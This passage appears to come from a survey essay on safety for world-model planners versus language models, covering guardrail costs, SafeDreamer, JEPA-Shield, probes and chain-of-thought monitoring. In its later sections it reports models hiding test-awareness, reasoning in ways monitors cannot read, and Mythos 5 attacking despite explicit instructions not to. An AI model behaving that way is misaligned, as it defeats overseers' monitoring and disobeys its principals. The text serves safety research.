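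This penalty resembles CriticJEPA's anchor more than MOPO's penalty, because it measures distance from earlier behaviour rather than estimating error. It is more dependable in one respect, because developers can compute the probability of any sampled answer under both models, while a planner's uncertainty is an estimate from networks that may all make the same mistake. But distance is only loosely related to harm, since a fluent, flattering and false answer may be close to what the starting model would have written.

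A language model also has a much richer starting point. It can stay close to a model of human writing and still do an enormous range of tasks, while keeping many human habits of caution. A planner that stays close to V-JEPA 2-AC's robot data has less than 62 hours of arm movements to draw on. But the planner's builder has more control after training, because $\lambda$ is part of the run-time objective and can be raised when a child is in the kitchen, whereas changing $\beta$ means training the language model again.

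## Adding guardrail objectives and checking that they hold

A planner that only takes actions its world model predicts accurately can still swing a knife past a child, because the task objective has no term that penalizes doing so. LeCun proposes adding guardrail objectives to prevent this, and most of his argument that planning agents will be safe depends on them.

### LeCun's proposal

The idea goes back to LeCun's 2022 design, whose intrinsic cost covers the "violation of hard-coded behavioral constraints", as Meta AI put it. In slides for a March 2024 Harvard lecture, he drew the guardrails as separate, immutable terms that score the whole predicted trajectory. If the kitchen robot's plan clears the table but moves a knife within ten centimetres of a child, the guardrail cost rises at that step, even though the final state is fine.

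The slides also cover uncertainty. A world model can predict several possible outcomes for the same plan, and the planner can judge the plan by the average or the worst of them. Suppose coffee spills in one of ten predicted outcomes, with a penalty of 50, and the other nine have no penalty. The average penalty is 5 and the worst is 50, so a cautious builder would have the planner use the worst. V-JEPA 2-AC predicts only one outcome per plan, so it can't use either method.

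LeCun wants guardrails at every level of a hierarchical planner. But in his April 2026 slides, he notes that higher levels keep fewer details, which he gives as the reason they can predict further ahead. A level that plans "get to the airport" doesn't represent pedestrians in its latent state, so only a lower level can check for them. The lower level may then find no safe way to follow the chosen route.

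LeCun gave his most concrete examples of guardrails in August 2025, after Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, called for AI with maternal instincts. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, LeCun described Hinton's proposal as a simplified version of his own approach. LeCun's guardrails would include submission to humans, empathy, and many simple rules, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm when people are nearby, especially while holding a kitchen knife.

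In a February 2025 talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that are safe "by design, not by fine-tuning", and said that language models rely on fine-tuning. In an interview that July, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), he argued that prompting a language model is a weak way to specify an objective because the prompt's effect depends entirely on training. He said the agent he proposes "can do nothing else but accomplish this objective subject to the guardrails".

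In the same interview, LeCun conceded that designing the objectives and guardrails is "not a solved problem". He still put the chance that an AI system will do something dangerous at about the chance that one's next jetliner will blow up. The interviewer, Nicholas Thompson, objected that aviation is among the most regulated industries in the world. LeCun answered that medical and driving systems also need testing and approval, but that chatbots don't, because they can do little harm. His comparison also relies on the decades engineers have spent making jet engines reliable, and nobody has spent that long on guardrails for latent planners.

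### Penalties and hard constraints

LeCun describes guardrails in two ways that are not equivalent. His 2024 slides have the planner minimise the guardrail costs together with the task cost, which makes them penalties:

$$\min_a\; C_{\text{task}}(a) + \lambda\, p(a).$$

Here $p(a)$ is the predicted chance that plan $a$ causes harm, and $\lambda$ is the weight. "Subject to the guardrails", on the other hand, suggests a hard constraint:

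$$\min_a\; C_{\text{task}}(a) \quad\text{subject to}\quad p(a) \le \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is a cap that no saving in task cost can override.

Suppose the kitchen robot can carry the hot mug the long way round the table or straight past a child's chair. The shortcut scores 3 units better on the task objective. Its true chance of scalding the child is 0.2, but the world model predicts 0.02.

| | Long way round | Shortcut, as predicted | Shortcut, in reality |
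|---|---|---|---|
| Task cost | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of harm | 0 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Penalty with a weight of 100 | 0 | 2 | 20 |
| Total cost | 3 | 2 | 20 |
| Within a cap of 0.05? | yes | yes | no |

With the penalty, the planner takes the shortcut, because 2 is less than 3. The cap of 0.05 also allows the shortcut. Either guardrail would have blocked the shortcut if the prediction had been right.

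The hard constraint does help when a shortcut's benefit exceeds its penalty. If the model correctly predicted a chance of 0.2 and the shortcut saved 25 units, the penalty of 20 would be too small to prevent it, but the cap would still rule it out. A builder should therefore use constraints for serious harms. But sometimes no plan satisfies the constraint, so the robot also needs a safe fallback.

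A weight above 150, or a cap below 0.02, would have blocked the shortcut. But a builder who doesn't know the size of the model's error can't know how strict to make the guardrail, and a very strict one also blocks harmless plans.

### Four conditions for a working guardrail

A guardrail on predicted states protects people only if four things are true. Each of them has its own test.

1. Someone can define the harm. Give several people the same recorded scenes and check whether they agree on which ones are harmful.
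2. The latent state records it. Encode real frames from harmful and harmless scenes, and count how many harmful ones the detector misses.
3. The world model predicts it. Run the detector on predicted states for recorded actions that led to harm, and see how many more it misses.
4. The search can't find plans that fool the detector. Let the planner choose plans with the guardrail switched on, execute them in a simulator, and count the approved plans that cause harm.

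The second condition can't be taken for granted. Zou (2026) points out in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that world models are not usually designed to represent safety-relevant meaning, and that safety constraints often remain outside the model. The third condition requires more than correlation. Zou argues that a model may learn that collisions are common in poor visibility, but a safety case has to establish what happens to a particular vehicle when visibility gets worse.

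LeCun's four examples fare very differently.

| Guardrail | Definable? | In the latent state? | Predictable? | Hard to fool? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't run people over | Yes | Usually, if the camera sees them | For a few seconds, since people move on their own | Needs testing |
| Don't swing the arm near people, especially with a knife | Yes, once "near" and "swing" have numbers | Only if the person and the knife are both in view | The arm, fairly well; the people, less so | Needs testing |
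| Empathy | Roughly, through people's ratings | Doubtful | Not by current planners | No |
| Submission to humans | Not yet | Spoken orders perhaps, but not who has authority | Not by current planners | No |

Submission fails the first condition because two people may give conflicting orders, and someone has to decide whose orders count. It could also be easy to satisfy in the wrong way, since a robot that scores well by obeying every order it hears can stay out of earshot. Giving people the heroin drips that Byrnes imagined would be the equivalent for empathy.

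The simple rules are therefore much more workable than the two broad ones, submission and empathy, and they are the ones that existing systems have begun to implement. This helps someone building a kitchen robot, but it gives less support to LeCun's larger claim, because very capable agents would depend most on the two broad rules.

### SafeDreamer

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) added safety costs to a Dreamer agent and tested it mainly in Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks where a robot must reach targets or push a box while avoiding pillars, vases and moving obstacles. The world model learns to predict cost as well as reward, and separate critics estimate the cost and reward beyond the planning horizon.

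One version plans at run time, using a variant of the cross-entropy method. It simulates 500 random action sequences of 15 steps and picks out those whose predicted cost is below a limit. If enough sequences pass, it ranks the passing ones by reward. If too few pass, it ignores reward and ranks all the sequences by predicted cost, lowest first. It repeats this for six rounds. The limit is almost a hard constraint, but when no plan meets it, the agent still acts on the one with the lowest predicted cost.

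Another version doesn't search at run time. It trains a policy in imagination, using a penalty whose weight adjusts itself:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J^R(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J^C(\pi) - b\bigr),$$

where $J^R$ is the expected reward, $J^C$ the expected cost and $b$ the limit. While the cost is above the limit, training raises $\lambda$, and once the cost is below it, $\lambda$ falls. This saves the builder from guessing a weight. But the limit applies to an average. With a limit of 2, an agent could run up a cost of 100 in one episode out of a hundred and still comply, provided the other 99 were clean.

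On five tasks with camera input, this second version earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier safe agent with a world model. Its measured safety violations were 94.3% lower than LAMBDA's and averaged close to zero. In other simulations, greater safety reduced reward, though not always by much.

| Simulation | Dreamer: reward | Dreamer: cost | SafeDreamer: reward | SafeDreamer: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
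| Car racing (skidding costs 1 per step) | 775 | 580 | 763 | 0.04 |
| FormulaOne (avoiding barriers and fences) | 32.2 | 56.4 | 25.3 | 0.43 |

The results were more mixed in a driving simulator. SafeDreamer reached its destination in all ten test runs, but it spent an average of 2.2 steps per run in a collision or off the road. Huang and colleagues don't guarantee that any given run will be safe.

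The headline figure of 94.3% comes from the version that learned caution in training and then acts without checking its plans, much as a language model does. It is therefore also not evidence for safety "by design" in LeCun's sense. Run-time planning did earn more reward when obstacles moved, probably because the planner could predict where they were going.

Huang and colleagues used a cost limit of 2 instead of 0 on the camera tasks because the learned cost models predict small positive costs even in safe states. With a limit of 0, the planner might reject every plan. They also tested a planner that used the real simulator as its world model. Its predictions were exact, but it still struggled to stay safe among moving obstacles. It looked only 15 steps ahead and had no critic to estimate the cost after that.

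The agent's ability to lower cost also depended greatly on the size of the latent state and on a training term that makes the model reconstruct its observations. JEPAs, the kind of model LeCun prefers, have no such term. SafeDreamer is therefore weaker evidence for guardrails on a JEPA than on a Dreamer model, and a builder who uses a JEPA has more reason to test the second condition.

### JEPA-Shield: a guardrail with error margins

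Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026) present the most complete guardrail for a JEPA planner in *JEPA-Shield*. They trained LeWorldModel on parking manoeuvres seen from above, then froze it. In their hardest task, the planner must park a tractor with a trailer without colliding, leaving the lot or jackknifing (letting the trailer fold towards the tractor).

Kim and colleagues' planner checks safety using ordinary geometry, such as whether the trailer's outline overlaps a parked car, rather than judging it in the latent space. One added network converts the predicted latent states into positions in metres and headings in degrees, and another marks the unsafe areas in the current camera image. At the start of each plan, the system reads the angle between tractor and trailer from a sensor, so it doesn't rely on the latent state for it.

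#### How it calculates the margins

The predicted positions contain errors, so the system surrounds each position with a margin. It sets each margin's size using conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a model's past errors to bound its next error.

Kim and colleagues took 1,000 recorded manoeuvres that had played no part in training. For each one they compared the predicted and the real motion, and calculated the score

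$$R = \max_{h,d}\; \frac{\lvert \text{real}_{h,d} - \text{predicted}_{h,d}\rvert}{\sigma_{h,d}}.$$

Here $h$ is the number of steps ahead and $d$ is a coordinate, such as the tractor's heading. The scale $\sigma_{h,d}$ is the largest error in the training data for that coordinate and step, which keeps errors in predictions many steps ahead from dominating. Each manoeuvre gets one number, taken from its worst moment.

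They then sorted the 1,000 scores and took the 951st smallest, $\hat q$. The margin for each coordinate and step is $\hat q\,\sigma_{h,d}$. For example, if $\hat q$ is 0.6 and the largest training error in position was 0.5 metres at two seconds and 1 metre at four seconds, the margins are 0.3 and 0.6 metres. If the next manoeuvre is like the recorded ones, there is at least a 95% chance that its real path stays within the margins at every step.

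The margins matter especially for the trailer. A 5-degree error in the heading of an 8-metre trailer moves its rear end by 0.7 metres, even when the planned path is nearly straight.

#### How the backup manoeuvre works

A constraint can rule out every plan, so the shield always leaves the agent a way to stop.

1. Start from a stopping manoeuvre that satisfies every constraint, margins included.
2. Take the first 0.2 seconds of the candidate plan and add a stop after it. Check the worst position within the margins at each step, and check that the vehicle comes to rest somewhere safe.
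3. If this passes, try the first 0.4 seconds followed by a stop, and so on.
4. At the first failure, go back to the last version that passed.

If a plan begins safely but ends in a collision, the shield keeps the safe beginning and replaces the rest with a stop. It does this for every candidate plan, 640 per round for the tractor-trailer, and again for the final plan. The final plan needs its own check because the planner produces it by averaging candidates, and the average of several safe plans can be unsafe, as with the paths on either side of the wine glass. The vehicle then carries out the first 0.2 seconds of the final plan and plans again.

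#### Results

Kim and colleagues ran 96 parking tasks with each version.

| Version, on tractor-trailer parking | Parked successfully | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel with a penalty for low predicted clearance | 35.4% | 41.7% |
| JEPA-Shield without the shield | 60.4% | 34.4% |
| JEPA-Shield | 82.3% | 0% |

The first row shows the kind of guardrail most builders would try first. A probe reads the distance to the nearest obstacle from the latent state, and a large penalty applies when that distance is negative. With this guardrail, two in five runs were still unsafe. Comparing the first row with the second doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because the two versions also predict motion differently.

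The last two rows differ only in the shield. Without it, 33 of the 96 runs were unsafe, and with it, none were. Successful runs rose by 21 and safe failures by 12, so the shield mostly replaced unsafe runs with completed tasks rather than safe failures. With the shield but without the margins, success was 72.9%, and some runs were unsafe again.

The full system also had no unsafe runs on two car-parking benchmarks, one of them a photorealistic reconstruction of a real car park. That makes 288 runs without a violation. With so few runs, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 1%, which would be far less safe than a jetliner.

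Kim and colleagues cite other 2026 work that, like JEPA-Shield, calibrates a latent world model's errors before constraining the planner.

### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee covers a single plan. If the vehicle carries out that plan without replanning, it satisfies the physical constraints at every check with a probability of at least 95%. The guarantee depends on several assumptions, and a builder needs to review them all.

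The most doubtful assumption is that the chosen plan resembles the calibration data. Conformal prediction requires the new case and the calibration cases to be exchangeable, which roughly means that nobody could tell them apart by how they were produced. Kim and colleagues calibrated on recorded actions from experts and controllers, but a search picks the plan that the vehicle executes. They state that the guarantee doesn't cover all the candidate plans at once, and that it applies only if the selected plan meets the exchangeability assumption.

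There is good reason to think that the margins often won't hold for the plan the planner chooses. If 5% of the 3,840 candidates in a tractor-trailer search had errors beyond their margins, that would be 192 candidates, and the planner would tend to select those whose errors make a bad plan look good. In the CriticJEPA experiments on a different task, the world model's optimistic bias was about nine times as large for plans from a gradient search as for recorded actions, so margins based on the recorded actions would have been far too narrow. JEPA-Shield's planner uses sampling and checks geometry, which should reduce this problem, but Kim and colleagues didn't measure by how much.

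A builder can calibrate on the planner's own plans by running the planner in a simulator, executing each chosen plan to the end, and calculating the scores from the world model's prediction errors. Margins based on these scores change which plans the planner chooses, so the builder should repeat the test on fresh problems.

The other assumptions are easier to judge.

- The map of unsafe areas must err on the side of caution. The margins cover errors in predicted motion only, so they offer no protection if the second network misses a parked car.
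- Obstacles must stay still while the plan lasts, which is about five seconds for the tractor-trailer. A pedestrian breaks this assumption.
- A safe stopping manoeuvre must exist at the start. That is reasonable in a car park, but a robot arm with a toppling stack of plates can't make itself safe by stopping.
- The checks apply only every 0.2 seconds. At the top speed of 1.5 metres per second, the vehicle moves 30 centimetres between two checks.

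The real system also replans every 0.2 seconds, so a 25-second manoeuvre involves more than a hundred plans. A 95% guarantee for each plan therefore guarantees almost nothing about the whole manoeuvre. Going outside the margins doesn't necessarily cause a collision, and replanning corrects many errors, which is presumably why the observed record is so much better than the guarantee. A builder should therefore use the guarantee to set the margins and tests to estimate the accident rate.

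A person can also mislead a latent planner by deliberately altering what the camera sees, and margins calculated from ordinary recordings do not account for this.

### Refusals and classifiers in language models

Language models have a different kind of guardrail. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of safe answers, then use human ratings or written principles to make it more likely to refuse harmful requests. Many also add classifiers, which are separate networks that read the request or the answer and block it if it looks harmful. Yung-Chen Tang, writing for a Munich institute for AI ethics, describes the training methods and warns that further fine-tuning can undermine them.

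LeCun thinks this approach can't work in principle, and by May 2026 he was calling language models intrinsically unsafe, according to French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*. In a 2024 interview, recorded in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he argued that people ask similar questions, so fine-tuning can cover perhaps 80% of them. But he said the prompts used in training are a tiny share of all possible prompts, and the model can fail badly on the rest. His examples were a random string of characters that defeats the safety training and a question that gets a nonsensical answer once a few of its words are in another language.

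Fridman asked how many of the prompts people actually write would break the system. LeCun replied that the tail of unusual questions is very long, and that a model fine-tuned for all of them would amount to a giant lookup table. A lookup table is a poor description of the models of 2026, which work for hours through situations nobody wrote into their training. But his narrower point about the long tail still holds, because nobody can test a model on every prompt.

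The parking experiments offer some support for LeCun. Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned a large pretrained model that goes straight from images to actions. It parked the car in 100% of the situations it had trained on but in only 15.6% of new ones. In the new situations, 77.1% of its runs were unsafe, while all of JEPA-Shield's runs were safe.

However, the argument about coverage applies to planners too. V-JEPA 2-AC's robot data covers a tiny share of what an arm can do in a kitchen. Even if the rule "keep the knife half a metre from people" applies everywhere, the model's prediction of where the knife will be can be wrong in situations the data doesn't cover. LeCun's design moves the problem of coverage from the rule to the world model and the detector. This is a real improvement when the model has to predict a vehicle's motion over five seconds, but only a small one when it has to predict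 whether somebody will feel humiliated.

Language models handle vague harms of that second kind better. A request for help humiliating a colleague involves no distance or angle that a constraint could limit, but a language model can recognise the harm from what it learned about people. In the simulated security exercises, most of the models that refrained from delivering malicious code did so mainly because they judged it harmful or out of scope, and latent planners have no variable for "out of scope".

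Language models lack anything like the 95% bound. Mythos 5 sometimes attacked even when explicitly told not to, and nobody could have derived the rate beforehand. A developer could calibrate a classifier by the same conformal method, using a sample of harmful requests to set its threshold. The bound would then hold for requests like those in the sample, but people trying to get past the classifier would word their requests differently, just as a search can choose plans unlike those used for calibration. The planner's builder can at least run the search in a simulator and calibrate on the plans it finds, whereas a language model developer has to wait for users to invent new attacks or pay people to try.

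## Reading the agent's plans and predictions

A guardrail checks predicted states automatically, but a person could also look at them. The 2022 post *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence* argues that LeCun's design would make interpretability (finding out what a network computes) much easier. Because the agent plans explicitly, its operators could see what it is about to do and stop any plan that contains a catastrophic state. In the comments, the post's author adds that every action has a clear causal explanation, which is that the agent predicted it would lead to a particular low-cost outcome.

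Suppose the kitchen robot carries a mug the long way round the table. Its log shows a total penalty of 3 for this plan and 5 for the shortcut, all from the guardrail that keeps hot drinks away from the child's chair. RL-trained language models don't keep a record like this.

The record is useful only if people can decode the predicted states, the plan caused the action, and the model keeps facts that an inspector needs even if the task doesn't require them. Some of the post's readers doubted that people could decode the states. One called the design a pile of vectors with a cost function attached. Another thought that it might be impossible to interpret, but that other designs would be even worse.

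### What probes can read

Small probes recover simple physical quantities from latent states quite well. Maes and colleagues could read the positions of the gripper and the cube well from LeWorldModel's latent states. Probes on DINO-WM, whose image encoder had much more pretraining, were clearly better at recovering the speed of the joints and the direction the gripper faced.

Speeds are generally harder to read, because a falling glass and a glass held in mid-air can look the same in a single frame. *Is Forward Prediction Enough?* (2026) used a linear probe to estimate the gripper's velocity from pairs of neighbouring latent states in LeWorldModel. The estimates had a correlation of 0.44 with the true values, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation. The paper's own training method, which ties latent states to the robot's physical state, raised the correlation to 0.69 without training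 on gripper velocity directly.

A successful probe shows that the encoder recorded a fact about the present, but an inspector wants to read the future. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested predictions separately. They let a model predict $H$ steps ahead from a recorded series of actions, then compared the predicted latent state $\hat z_H$ with the state $z_H$ that the encoder produced from the real observations:

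$$\mathrm{LRC}(H) = R^2(z_H, \hat z_H).$$

This latent rollout consistency is 100% for perfect predictions and about zero for predictions no better than always guessing the average state. The tests covered three simple simulated tasks and three models: DreamerV3, LeWorldModel and TD-MPC2, a planner that also uses a learned policy and a learned estimate of future reward. The table shows some results for swinging up and balancing a pole on a cart.

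| Model | Input | Consistency at 10 steps | Consistency at 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | Exact physical state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2 | One image plus true velocities | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWorldModel | Exact physical state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 |
| LeWorldModel | One image plus true velocities | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

Given an image and the true velocities, TD-MPC2 earned almost as much reward as with the exact state, although its predictions 30 steps ahead were nearly useless. Probes could read velocities from its latent states with about 2% of the error of a probe trained on shuffled labels. An inspector who applied those probes to the thirtieth predicted state would therefore get precise-looking numbers that were mostly wrong. LeWorldModel predicted well from the same input but scored badly, because swinging the pole up takes longer than 30 steps.

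Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present these results as counterexamples, so the results don't show that every latent model has the same faults. But they do give builders another reason to test every probe on predicted states, especially those many steps ahead. Even an accurate probe only shows what the model predicts, and when a planner has exploited the model's errors, the predicted ending usually looks ordinary.

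### Whether the plan caused the action

In LeWorldModel and V-JEPA 2-AC, camera input reaches the motors only through the search, so the plan does cause the action. A builder can also test which terms of the cost function affected the plan. For the mug's route, the builder can restore the same starting state and random seed, remove the guardrail term and run the search again. If the robot now takes the shortcut, the guardrail term had been preventing it.

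TD-MPC2's actions are harder to explain. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed its learned policy, reward and value networks and planned with its predictions alone, the versions with accurate predictions did as well as before. Two of the versions trained on images, one for the pendulum and one for the cart and pole, lost most of their reward. The removed networks had been making up for poor predictions, so the predictions were only part of the reason for each action.

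LeWorldModel has no such networks, but LeCun's full design has a critic, and the 2022 post describes an optional policy network that learns to imitate the planner's past choices. That network would act much faster than a search, which would make it attractive where planning takes 16 seconds per action, but it would leave no plan to read. Learned proposals have a milder effect. In CriticJEPA, predicted costs explain why the agent picked one proposal over the others, but not why the proposer suggested those plans.

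### What a value-equivalent model can leave out

Some world models learn only what helps them predict reward. Researchers call a model value equivalent if it predicts the right total reward for every policy in some set, whatever else it gets wrong. For a sequence of $h$ actions, the real and predicted totals are

$$v = \sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k} \quad\text{and}\quad \hat v = \sum_{k=0}^{h-1} \gamma^k u_k,$$

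where $r$ stands for the rewards the agent really receives, $u$ for those the model predicts, and $\gamma$ for the discount rate. Value equivalence requires the two totals to match on average for each policy. It doesn't require the latent states to resemble anything in the room.

Suppose the kitchen robot is rewarded only for clearing items, and a toddler sitting in the corner never affects how many it clears. A value-equivalent model can then use the same latent state whether or not the toddler is there. If it does, no probe or other interpretability tool could detect the toddler from that state, because the encoder has discarded the information.

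MuZero is the best-known model of this kind. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained 30 agents on each of two simple control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. The models predicted the rewards of the agents' own behaviour almost perfectly over short horizons, but the errors grew with the number of steps and were larger for action sequences that the agent was unlikely to choose. When the researchers removed the learned policy that guides MuZero's search, planning with the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout.

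MuZero's model is least accurate for plans the agent was unlikely to choose, which limits the questions an inspector can use it to answer. After an accident, the most useful question is often why the agent did not do something else, and the answer depends on the model's predictions for those plans.

It can also be unclear whether MuZero's search determined a move. In an earlier study that He and colleagues cite, searching after training added little, in most domains, to what the policy network did alone. The search helped substantially in the three tasks that He and colleagues tested themselves. A builder can check a particular agent by running the policy network without the search and counting how often the chosen move changes.

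JEPAs keep more information than MuZero has to, since they must predict the whole next latent state, but they can still drop facts that don't help prediction. A builder can list safety facts, such as whether a child is present or the hob is hot, and add a training term that makes them predictable from the latent state. This needs labelled data and protects only the listed facts.

Another option is a model whose predictions people can look at directly. Wang and colleagues compare several kinds. Models that generate video are easy to inspect, but realistic pictures can hide physical mistakes. Models that track objects and their positions make the geometry explicit but may miss a rare or hidden object.

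### The world model inside a capable agent

The comparison so far assumes that a language model agent has no world model to read. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) prove that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned one, however its developers built it. Their result applies to agents that receive a goal and choose actions to reach it.

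A goal in the theorem is a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent must succeed with at least $1-\delta$ times the probability that the best possible agent would, on every goal of this kind. Its choices then determine an estimate $\hat P$ of every transition probability $P$, the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

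$$\lvert \hat P - P \rvert \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof recovers these probabilities by giving the agent either-or goals. In a simplified version, the kitchen robot will push a plate 100 times, and each push has a 20% chance of tipping it over. Before starting, the robot must turn left to aim for at most $r$ tips, or right to aim for more than $r$. A competent robot turns right when $r$ is 10 and left when $r$ is 30. The robot switches direction at 20, so an observer can estimate the probability as 20 in 100 without inspecting the network's internals. Repeating this for every state, action and next state gives the whole world model.

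With $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error bound is about 0.06 for a true probability of 0.2. For a true probability of 0.01, it is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's standard while treating a one-in-a-hundred accident as impossible, and safety inspectors often want to know about rare accidents.

The theorem also assumes a finite world that the agent observes completely, with fixed probabilities and a way to get from every state to every other. A kitchen where glasses break doesn't meet the last assumption unless someone replaces them. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their world. Richens and colleagues also prove that the argument fails for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, because such an agent can perform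 perfectly even if nobody can learn anything about the transition probabilities from its choices.

They tested a simpler version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The average error fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ as the agents learned to achieve longer goals, even though every agent failed completely on some goals and so broke the theorem's main assumption. The open internet has far more possible states, and nobody could ask a language model agent about each transition.

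The result still weakens LeCun's claim that language model agents have no way to imagine the effects of their actions. If such an agent reliably achieves long sequences of goals, its behaviour must encode a good deal of information about those effects. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting that knowledge and using it to check the agent's plans. They add that the theorem does not show that the agent uses its world model to plan, or what the agent believes.

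A further problem for alignment is that the method requires already knowing the agent's goal, because it infers the world model from that goal and the agent's choices. If a robot always walks around a rug, it might predict that it would slip, or its objective might penalise dirty footprints, and its path alone doesn't show which. The builder of a planner can check by reading the cost function, but people studying an RL-trained language model are usually trying to find out its goal.

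### Planning in networks that have no planner

Researchers have also found plans inside networks that nobody designed to plan. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The agent was trained only by reinforcement learning and had no separate world model or search procedure.

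Researchers trained probes to detect concepts useful for planning, then used them to watch plans form in the agent's internal activity. Editing those plans changed the agent's behaviour, so the plans were a cause of what it did. The agent's planning resembled a search that runs forwards and backwards in parallel. The agent also solved more puzzles when it had extra time to compute, and it began to benefit from extra time at the same point in training as the plans appeared.

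Language models can plan ahead too. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Before the model wrote the second line, its internal activity represented "rabbit" as a possible last word. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted a representation of "green" instead, it wrote a line that led naturally to "green".

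These cases show that a network trained to output actions or words can choose an ending first and work towards it. The networks' plans were also much harder to read than a planner's log. Bush and colleagues had to guess which concepts to look for, find them in the network and show that they affected its behaviour, whereas the builder of a planner already knows where the plan is stored.

That advantage could shrink if planning also develops in unexpected parts of a world-model agent. The 2022 post warns that if developers train all the components together, the world model or the configurator might learn its own policy. One commenter was moderately optimistic, because a component trained on a narrow task is less likely to learn anything else. The predictor in LeWorldModel fits this description because it learns from recorded data and its training never involves the planner's cost function.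 Later training the world model to improve the agent's reward would weaken this protection.

### Reasoning in words

Many RL-trained language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak and colleagues from several AI companies and research institutes argued that this offers a valuable opportunity for safety. On hard enough problems, a model has to use the text as working memory, so a person or another program can read part of the thinking that leads to the answer. They called the opportunity fragile because further training could make the text less informative, especially if developers reward reasoning that looks good, and future designs might not reason in words at all.

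Words can express things that no current planner represents. For example, investigators could read Mythos 5's justification for its attack in the text it wrote. A log of latent states and costs from V-JEPA 2-AC would show where the gripper was going, but the system does not represent the difference between a real person and a simulated one.

However, a model's text may leave out what drives its behaviour, and this concern is growing as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

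One response is to translate a language model's internal activity into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) does this with two copies of the model being studied. One copy turns a list of internal numbers into a written description. The other rebuilds the numbers from the description alone, and reinforcement learning trains both copies to bring the rebuilt numbers closer to the originals. If a description leaves out something important, the rebuilt numbers are less accurate.

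Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their findings with other methods. They also used a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, and agents with the translations did better than those without. But the training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so a fluent description could still include false details.

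These tools are part of a wider shift in interpretability research. Lindsey says that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely, which has proved difficult, and towards safety uses that could produce results within 18 months. Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools that translate internal activity to check its deployed models, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Neel Nanda and seven colleagues, describes a similar shift at Google DeepMind.

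The method would be hard to replicate for a latent planner because it relies on a model that already writes fluently. V-JEPA 2-AC has no language, so its builder needs a separate probe and a set of labels for each question. If nobody thinks to train a probe for the toddler, the toddler will not appear in any description.

Readings from a planner are easier to verify, though. If a probe shows that the model predicts the mug will be 20 centimetres from the table's edge, researchers can run the action in a simulator and measure the distance. If a translation indicates that a language model suspects a test, they have nothing comparable to measure. They can look for the same suspicion with another method, or change the internal activity and see whether the model behaves differently.

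## Joining language models to world models, or separating prediction from action

Planners make physical predictions that people can check, while language models represent ideas, such as permission and distress, that no current planner represents. Some researchers want to combine planners with language models, and others want to keep a powerful predictor without the part that acts.

### Language model agents that consult a world model

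In the simplest combination, a language model still chooses the actions but receives a forecast before it acts. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps. Its world models were also language models, usually the same model as the agent. The world model received the situation, a proposed action and the safety rules, and predicted in words what might go wrong.

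Four language models worked as agents on simulated office tasks and household chores, each under three conditions. In the first, the agent had no forecasts. In the second, forecasts were optional, and the agent could request one and then ignore it. In the third, checks were compulsory, and a guard blocked actions with a high predicted risk, so the agent had to propose something else. The table gives scores out of 100 on the office tasks, where safety means keeping to limits on tools, files and the flow of information.

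| Agent | Safety: no forecasts | Safety: optional | Safety: compulsory | Completion: no forecasts | Completion: optional | Completion: compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

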